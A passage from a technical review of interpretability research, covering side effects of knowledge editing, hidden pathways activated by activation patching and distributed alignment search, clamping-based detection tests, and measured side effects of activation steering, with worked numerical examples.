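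In the main experiment, Gu and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Uncertainty rose by 12% to 86% in all 24 combinations of editor, model and dataset. It also rose with four other editors on Llama 3 8B. One of these, IKE, puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, yet uncertainty still rose by 16% to 79%. Some of the increase may therefore come from conflict between the new fact and what the model learned in training, rather than from damage to the weights. The protocol can detect an unstable answer that a first-token score misses, but it cannot by itself identify the cause.

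Gu and colleagues applied the protocol only after single edits. For series of edits, they tracked the length of the vector that the editor computes for each new fact. With MEMIT, this length averaged 23 for a single edit and eventually grew far beyond 64, the typical length of an activation. ROME's vectors grew the least. The growth is only indirect evidence that interference accumulates, since a longer vector does not necessarily produce a wrong answer.

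### Which facts do damage and which suffer it

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an invented world of 200 entities and 50 relations, because nobody knows exactly which facts an ordinary language model has stored. Each fact was a three-token sequence of subject, relation and object. The models used the GPT-2 architecture with 6, 12 or 24 layers and learned about 99% of the facts, so almost any wrong answer after a ROME edit was a result of the edit.

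They built two such worlds. In the even one, all pairs of entities were equally likely to be connected. In the uneven one, which is more like real knowledge, a few entities had many connections and most had few. The table shows the percentage of answers that survived an edit, and the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the overall loss of accuracy after an edit to that subject.

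| World | Layers | Same relation, other subject | Same subject, other relation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 100 | 57 | 0.26 |
| | 12 | 100 | 40 | 0.32 |
| | 24 | 99 | 36 | 0.33 |
| Uneven | 6 | 100 | 48 | 0.82 |
| | 12 | 100 | 25 | 0.89 |
| | 24 | 100 | 17 | 0.94 |

Editing a well-connected subject did the most damage in the uneven world. This is partly because a subject with 40 facts can lose more of them than one with three, even if each fact is equally at risk. Either way, an edit about a famous person or a large country may put more answers at risk than one about an obscure actress.

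Damage also tended to be greater when the edit had to move the subject's internal vector further. The correlation was about 0.3 in the even world, 0.64 and 0.71 in two of the uneven models, and close to zero in the third. Takahashi and colleagues infer that subjects firmly embedded in the model are riskier to edit, but they measured the size of the change, not how firmly the subjects were embedded.

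In all six models, other facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. In five of the six, facts whose answers lay in a crowded region of the model's internal space were also affected more, although some of the differences were tiny.

A third factor, which Takahashi and colleagues call distortion, is less informative. It is the change in a fact's output vector divided by the change in the subject's vector. The divisor is the same for all facts about the same subject, so distortion is largely just a measure of how much each output changed.

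The facts that survived almost perfectly are the kind that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test. The study used only one editor, ROME, and an invented world far simpler than a real one. But GPT-2 XL also lost many other facts about the edited subject when tested on RippleEdits.

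## Activation patching in networks where the true mechanism is known

Takahashi and colleagues built an invented world because it is hard to know what a model has learned, and studies of activation patching face the same difficulty. A patch can produce the expected answer without showing that the model reaches it the same way when nobody intervenes. A patched activation combines parts of two runs, and there may be no text that would make the model compute that combination. Researchers have therefore studied networks small enough to work through by hand, and language models in which they planted a mechanism.

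### How a patch leaves the natural states

A minimal example comes from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that a model's activations for one class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. A researcher copies the first coordinate of one activation, $c + (r, 0)$, into another, $c + (0, r)$, and leaves the second coordinate alone. Both activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the result lies outside it:

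$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This pair is the extreme case. If both activations are random points in the disc, the patched one falls outside it about 9.5% of the time. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the patched activation. In such a box, the values one coordinate can take don't depend on the others, so any mix of coordinates from two natural activations is also natural. Real activations rarely have this property, because their coordinates tend to vary together.

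Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, rebuilding an activation from a small number of learned features, and patching along a learned direction. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

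Such a divergence can be harmless. If $W$ is the next weight matrix and $v$ is a change for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

so the change has no effect on anything that follows. Directions of this kind form the null space of $W$. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Changing its value from 3 to 1 may create a combination that no text produces, yet the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues stress that harmlessness depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change that leaves the output alone may still alter units on the way there, and would then mislead somebody studying those units.

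The more serious case is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. The patch may then produce the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

### A network small enough to check

Grant and colleagues built a network in which every step can be calculated. It takes four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

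$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural inputs. The average class-A input minus the average class-B input is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the patch adds this vector to each class-B input. This is the same operation as steering with a difference of means.

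| Input | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the class from B to A in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the output would count two successes. In case 2 the score comes from $u_1$, which also produces the score for one of the natural class-A inputs. In case 1 it comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural inputs, so the researcher can't learn from that success how the network normally recognizes class A.

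One way to check for this is to move the patched activation to the nearest point among the natural states and see whether the effect remains. Grant and colleagues report that projecting onto the region spanned by the class-A inputs removes the change of class, and they take this to confirm that the unnatural state had caused it. But the projection also removes the effect in case 2, where the patch used an ordinary unit. The region is the line segment between the two class-A inputs. Both patched activations project to its midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which has a score of exactly zero and is the only point on the segment that the network doesn't assign to class A. The projection therefore cannot distinguish the two routes here.

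A small extension of the network shows how a patch can pass a test and fail later. The network now has three outputs and a context value $v$, which stands for information from elsewhere in the text:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1.$$

The class is the one with the largest output, and a tie between A and B counts as A. The table shows the class at $v = 0$ and the value of $v$ above which the class becomes C.

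| Input | Class at $v = 0$ | Becomes C above |
|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | A | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | A | 1.5 |
| B, either case | B | 1.25 |
| B, case 1, patched | A | 0.75 |
| B, case 2, patched | A | 1.25 |

Grant and colleagues correctly write that a natural input would not lead to class C below a context value of 1, but the weights give a higher threshold of 1.25, because $y_C$ must exceed 0.25, not just zero. The patched case-1 input therefore gives class C at context values between 0.75 and 1.25, where no natural input does. This interval is twice as wide as the paper's threshold of 1 implies.

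A test at $v = 0$ would show the patch working as intended, but at $v = 1$ the same patch produces class C, which is neither the original class nor the intended one. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning one that has no visible effect in the tested contexts but alters behaviour in others. It happens here because the hidden unit $u_3$ contributes to class C as well as to class A.

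### The dispute over dormant routes

Researchers often want to locate a piece of information more precisely than a whole layer. They can patch a single direction, a unit vector $v$, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. To patch from run A into run B, they compute

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by gradient descent, adjusting $v$ until the patch makes the model answer as if the chosen piece of information had come from the other prompt. The training objective depends only on the answer, so it does not favor directions that the model itself uses.

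*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how activation patching can go wrong. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. The network has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit therefore carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because changing it cannot affect the output, and the second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

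With $x = 1$ in one run and $x = 5$ in another, patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives the hidden state $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit differs between the runs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the dormant unit. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

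Many such combinations are possible in large language models. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but an output of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in the model's middle layers signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP layer between them seemed to play no notable part.

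Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream after it. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
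| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the component of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output on its own, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction had neither problem. They even found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what a layer has learned.

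They also found that a rank-one edit such as ROME has approximately the same effect on an MLP layer as an intervention along a single direction, and that the intervention had almost no effect when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. ROME may therefore succeed in a layer by activating a dormant route, whether or not the fact was stored there. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME also works in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

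In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, accept most of the measurements but dispute what they mean. When they repeated the name experiment, searching the residual stream let them change about 70% of answers, and searching the MLP layer let them change 4%, close to the original figures. They regard the 4% result as a failure to find any relevant structure rather than a false discovery.

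They also criticize the measure of removed preference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measure shows a fall of about 50% although the answer is the same. This is correct, but GPT-2 small's preference was much stronger than in that example. It initially favoured the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference on the logit scale leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that several components often share such a signal, so three with an effect this large would change the answer.

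Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that removing the disconnected part of a direction also rules out the correct direction. In the copying network, the third unit is the true route, but most of its direction lies in the null space of the output weights. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. However, this calculation uses the vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length one. Rescaling restores the full effect, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it would make the problem worse.

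This doesn't make the test work in the small network, because the same calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer can affect it, and removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves only that one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the true one keeps 20%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 dimensions.

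In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues raise a further objection, arguing that such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer and would probably fail on any new pair. This criticism is fair for those experiments, but not for the name task, where the test used different names, objects and sentence templates from the search for the direction.

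The remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard natural variation in directions that later layers ignore as a fact about the model's geometry, and a direction that exploits it as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network makes the misleading direction the faithful one. Both sides could calculate the effect of any patch, but neither could check which route GPT-2 actually uses, so the experiments couldn't settle the disagreement.

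### Pathways planted in language models

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to existing models so that they would know the true mechanism. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

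A planted unit responds to a direction $u$ in the input $x$ of a later MLP layer:

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^{\top}x - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in D} u^{\top}x + \delta,$$

where $D$ is the set of benchmark prompts and $\delta$ a small margin. The threshold $b$ lies above the highest value that any of these prompts produces, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes the later layer past the threshold. Liu and Chen planted 24 units per configuration. An intervention can activate half of these by exaggerating a natural variation, and the others only by moving in directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

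They let the units act on the model in four ways:

- New units influence the output directly.
- The units drive one existing neuron.
- The units drive 64 existing neurons at once.
- The units drive 128 existing neurons, but each of these stays within the range it covers on natural prompts, so that only the combination is unusual.

To label an intervention, Liu and Chen ran it once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. If it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. The interventions included ordinary patches, mean differences at up to five times their normal strength and several versions of DAS. Many were deliberately stronger than usual, so the number of wrong-mechanism successes isn't an estimate of how often ordinary research goes wrong. The benchmark measures whether a test can distinguish wrong-mechanism successes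 from those that use the right mechanism.

### Distance at the patch and clamping further on

Liu and Chen score each test by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counted as half. Suppose the score is the distance from natural activations, two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 1 and 4, and three genuine ones have distances of 2, 3 and 5. The wrong-mechanism success has the larger distance in two of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. A perfect test would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5, so a test that scores 0.33 tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

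On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. The distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway, so a large distance was not a good sign that a patch was suspicious. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted shortcut lets a small change alter the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

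Treating small distances as suspicious, instead of large ones, would not solve the problem. On the verb task in the two Pythia models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.62, where the reversed rule would do no better than the original. Distances looked more useful when the analysis also included failed interventions, scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at finding interventions in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. A researcher who tested a detector on all interventions could therefore easily overestimate its value for checking successful ones.

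*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The library marks a patch as a likely spurious activation if it lies far from natural activations and has a large effect. Successful patches nearly always have a large effect, so among them the rule depends mainly on distance. The library uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. In Liu and Chen's experiments, that distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful patches, depending on the model, task and pathway.

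Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the patch. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record the range of values it takes in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every neuron clamped to its range and measure how much of the decision disappears. With $L$ for the logit difference between the two answers in the patched run and $L_{\text{clamped}}$ for the difference after clamping, the hidden-pathway contribution is

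$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(L)\,(L - L_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median natural } |L|}.$$

If the patched run favours "she" by 4, the clamped run favours it by only 1, and the typical natural margin is 2.5, the contribution is (4 − 1) / 2.5 = 1.2. In Grant and colleagues' small network, clamping also distinguishes the two patched inputs that projection treated alike. In case 1, clamping removes the whole score because $u_3$ is always zero on natural inputs. In case 2, the score remains because $u_1$ has a value that also occurs for class A.

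The table shows the AUROC among successful interventions. The first three kinds of pathway are "visible", meaning that at least one unit leaves its natural range, and the fourth is "in-range". For the last column, Liu and Chen projected the later activations onto nearby natural ones and then clamped them.

| Task and model | Visible: distance to nearest natural activation | Visible: clamping | In-range: clamping | In-range: projection and clamping |
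|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pronoun, Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pronoun, Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pronoun, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Verb, GPT-2 small | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Verb, Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Verb, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
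| Verb, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping reaches 0.82 to 1.00 for visible pathways in every model, partly because of how the test is designed. The new silent units have a natural range of zero, so clamping switches them off, and Liu and Chen also switch them off to decide which successes are wrong. The results for existing neurons are more informative because those neurons are also active on natural prompts.

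Clamping alone is unreliable for in-range pathways, as expected when no single neuron leaves its range. Projection helps in several cases because it can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. It still fails on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and no test reliably beat chance in Qwen2.5-7B.

Individual scores are also less stable than the averages suggest. The near-perfect results for the verb task in GPT-2 are based on only 14 to 27 wrong-mechanism successes for each kind of visible pathway. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the AUROC of clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. Clamping still outperformed distance, but a single configuration is not enough to compare tests with similar scores.

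### What a search finds when a shortcut exists

A search for an effective direction can systematically find hidden pathways that an ordinary patch might activate by accident. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways and counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, these made up 81% to 100% of successes in all four models. In GPT-2, the search changed the answer as intended in 87% to 91% of attempts. Researchers would normally treat that rate as strong evidence that the search had found the model's own mechanism.

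These directions had been tested on prompt pairs not used in the search. Such a held-out test can show that a direction doesn't merely fit a few examples, which was Wu and colleagues' concern about the experiments on facts. But it cannot show which route the direction uses, because a planted shortcut also works on new prompts of the same kind.

The share was lower on the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger. It was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase may reflect differences between the models other than size, but it is still a reason not to assume that a search that behaves well in GPT-2 will do so in a larger model.

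Liu and Chen also made the true mechanism unavailable to the search by excluding the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, this restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of attempts on average, depending on the model and pathway. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of these successes used planted pathways.

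These figures depend on how strong the shortcuts were. Liu and Chen set the strength of each unit so that exceeding its threshold by one natural standard deviation would change the logit difference by about 3, enough to multiply the odds of an answer by 20. The search would presumably find a weaker shortcut less often. The results support Makelov and colleagues' claim that a search can succeed by the wrong route, but they don't answer Wu and colleagues' question of how common such routes are in ordinary models.

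### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models to look for naturally occurring cases. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural margin (HPC above 1). With ordinary patches, mean differences and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. Except in Pythia-1.4B, the analysis included the task with two names that Makelov and colleagues had used.

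Restricted searches gave a similar result in Pythia-6.9B. When Liu and Chen excluded only the most variable direction and the one DAS had found, the search still succeeded in 24% to 33% of attempts, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a model can spread a signal over many directions, so a search may find a genuine part of it even after the main directions are excluded.

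Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30% of successes on the verb task being suspicious (49 of 154 with one direction excluded besides the DAS direction, and 47 of 155 with four excluded). On the pronoun task, the shares were 14% and 12%. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token and involved neurons that are normally active but were outside their usual range. The patched activations were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural ones than those of full patches at the same place. A distance check might therefore have flagged these cases, unlike most of the planted ones.

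Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no pathways to switch off to confirm them. Clamping can exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers respond to the clamping itself. The natural ranges also come from the same templated sentences that the researchers patched. A neuron value that never occurs in a sentence about a king from Paris may be common in other texts, so a pathway that looks hidden could be an ordinary mechanism for some other purpose.

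Liu and Chen also applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways to see what it would catch. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The near-absence of suspicious cases in the other models is therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on individual neurons leaving their range, but it is almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

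The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses routes through attention or other positions. It covered only every second MLP layer in the two largest models. In a small additional comparison, none of the 591 successes in Qwen2.5-1.5B were suspicious, and one of the 599 in its instruction-tuned version was, but the prompts were plain sentences to complete, not conversations.

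### Keeping interventions close to natural states

To keep DAS from drifting towards hidden pathways, Liu and Chen added a penalty for pushing later MLP activations away from those in natural runs with the intended answer. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so the unpenalized search had relied on planted pathways even though the model's own mechanism was available and nearly as effective.

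The penalty didn't help when the search could not use the true mechanism. The penalty lowered the success rate of restricted DAS on the same task, but planted pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2, and they advise against trusting restricted searches even when the penalty is used.

Grant and colleagues apply a penalty at the patched activation instead of in later layers. For each patch, they look up natural activations that carry the same information as the patched one should, and average them into a target $h_{CL}$. The penalty grows with the distance from this target and shrinks as the directions become more similar:

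$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{CL}).$$

In a seven-billion-parameter language model, adding this penalty with a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In a simulation with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along the relevant coordinates was 0.032 for a search that rewarded only the answer and 0.007 for one that used only this penalty. Both searches succeeded in more than 99% of cases. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the search. Across 30 searches, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in success on such classes, but these searches used different penalties and may differ in other ways too.

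Closeness to natural activations is still an imperfect goal. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and in Liu and Chen's results, the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the closer ones. Using an average as the target can also cause problems. In Grant and colleagues' four-input network, the average of the two class-A inputs is the midpoint whose score is zero, which the network doesn't recognize as class A. A penalty based on that average would pull every patch towards it. Averaging over inputs that are more alike would reduce this risk, but the researcher would have to know which inputs are alike in the relevant respect.

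Projection has the same weakness if the natural states don't form a simple shape, because a point between two natural states may not be natural. It seems more useful as part of a test than as a repair. Liu and Chen project later activations onto a small neighbourhood of natural ones, then check whether the decision stays the same. This detected many of the in-range pathways that clamping alone had missed.

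None of these methods directly tests for dormant behavioural changes. To find those, Grant and colleagues recommend repeating an intervention in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space. This would be easy in their network, where the context is a single number and the dangerous interval is 0.5 wide, so testing values from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25 would find it. A language model's contexts are texts, which can't be ordered this way, and Grant and colleagues accept that testing all of them is infeasible. Researchers can at least vary the subject, the format and the surrounding text, as well as the names in a fixed template. Liu and Chen's planted units were inactive on every benchmark prompt because they had set the thresholds using those prompts, so running more of the same prompts without an intervention could never have revealed the units.

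## Steering one behaviour and scoring many others

A steering vector that makes answers more thorough affects every answer the model writes, so it may also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues therefore steered one behaviour at a time and scored the model's answers on 67 behaviours. These range from asking clarifying questions and showing empathy to writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. They used three open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters).

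### From single answers to a matrix

For each behaviour $i$, they computed a direction $v_i$ as a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts and scaled it to length one. During generation they changed the activation $h$ at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v_i.$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With an $\alpha$ of 0.02, the added vector is 2% as long as a typical activation. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour.

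Strong steering makes a model's text break down, and the breaking point differs between directions. For each direction, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest window of strengths, from negative to positive, in which the text stayed coherent, and took five evenly spaced values from it. They wrote 96 prompts, 16 for each of six contexts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight."), coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The model answered every prompt four times at each strength. Across 67 behaviours, this gave about 128,000 answers per model (67 behaviours × 96 prompts × 5 strengths × 4 answers). Another AI model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

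For one prompt $p$, the 20 ratings $s_1, \dots, s_{20}$ of a scored behaviour $j$, given at strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{20}$ with mean $\bar{\alpha}$, show how that behaviour responds as the steering gets stronger. The slope $b_p$ of the best-fitting straight line summarizes this response, and the average slope over all $P$ prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix:

$$b_p = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{20} s_n\,(\alpha_n - \bar{\alpha})}{\sum_{n=1}^{20} (\alpha_n - \bar{\alpha})^2} \quad\text{and}\quad M_{ij} = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_P}{P}.$$

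Suppose the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average ratings at the five strengths are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3. The slope is 13, so the rating rises by 0.52 across this window of 0.04. If a second prompt has a slope of only 1, the two slopes average 7, which gives a rise of 0.28. Each row of the matrix is a steered behaviour and each column is a scored one. Ong and colleagues kept a row only if steering reliably changed its target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows in the three models. Behaviours whose rows were dropped remained as columns.

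Averaging over prompts can hide differences between them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. An entry near zero may therefore mean that steering had no effect or that opposite effects cancelled out. The data are also too imprecise to separate the contexts. When Ong and colleagues measured the differences between contexts in Gemma-3-4B on two separate halves of the prompts, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.28.

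### Controlling the share of false alarms

The matrix for Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 entries in which one behaviour might affect another. To test an entry, Ong and colleagues divided the average slope by its standard error, where $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts:

$$t_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\hat{\sigma}_{ij}/\sqrt{P}}.$$

This gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if steering had no effect on average. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 172 of the 3,432 entries would look like side effects even if none existed.

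False-discovery-rate control instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a researcher accepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Ong and colleagues used, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

The procedure accepts the $k$ smallest p-values, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false alarms among accepted results, here 5%. For five tests with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts three results, whereas the usual threshold of 0.05 would accept four. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, of which about 56 may be false alarms. The procedure doesn't identify which ones, and an effect can pass and still be too small to matter.

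### Many side effects, few patterns

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size, in rating points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The effect sizes in the table cover the whole window, from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification. Steering in only one direction from the unsteered model would produce roughly half as much change. The typical side effect is therefore small, although the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point.

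Steering with random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covers six entries and one random seed, which is weak support for a matrix with thousands of entries. Better evidence is that when each matrix was rebuilt on two separate sets of prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

The side effects are also strongly correlated, with a single pattern explaining about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Behaviours such as giving examples, building up an explanation and volunteering next steps increase together while short, punchy answers become rarer, or vice versa. For example, in Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies raised the initiative score by 1.09 points, the largest effect of all.

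Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects, so any tendency of the judge to rate longer answers higher explains little of these side effects. In the unsteered models' answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 ratings explained no more than 10% of the variance, so the rating scales do not all measure the same thing.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns there are. If $s_k$ is the share of the variance that pattern $k$ explains, the participation ratio is

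$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2}.$$

Two equal patterns give a ratio of 2, and two with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. With the columns rescaled so that the most sensitive behaviours did not dominate, the ratio was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled matrices.

Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the pattern of answers becoming more or less elaborate. In the two Gemma models, more than half of the combined squared effect on four core safety behaviours also lies outside it, so a test that measured only elaborateness would be least informative where a failure may matter most.

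### Why similar directions are a poor guide

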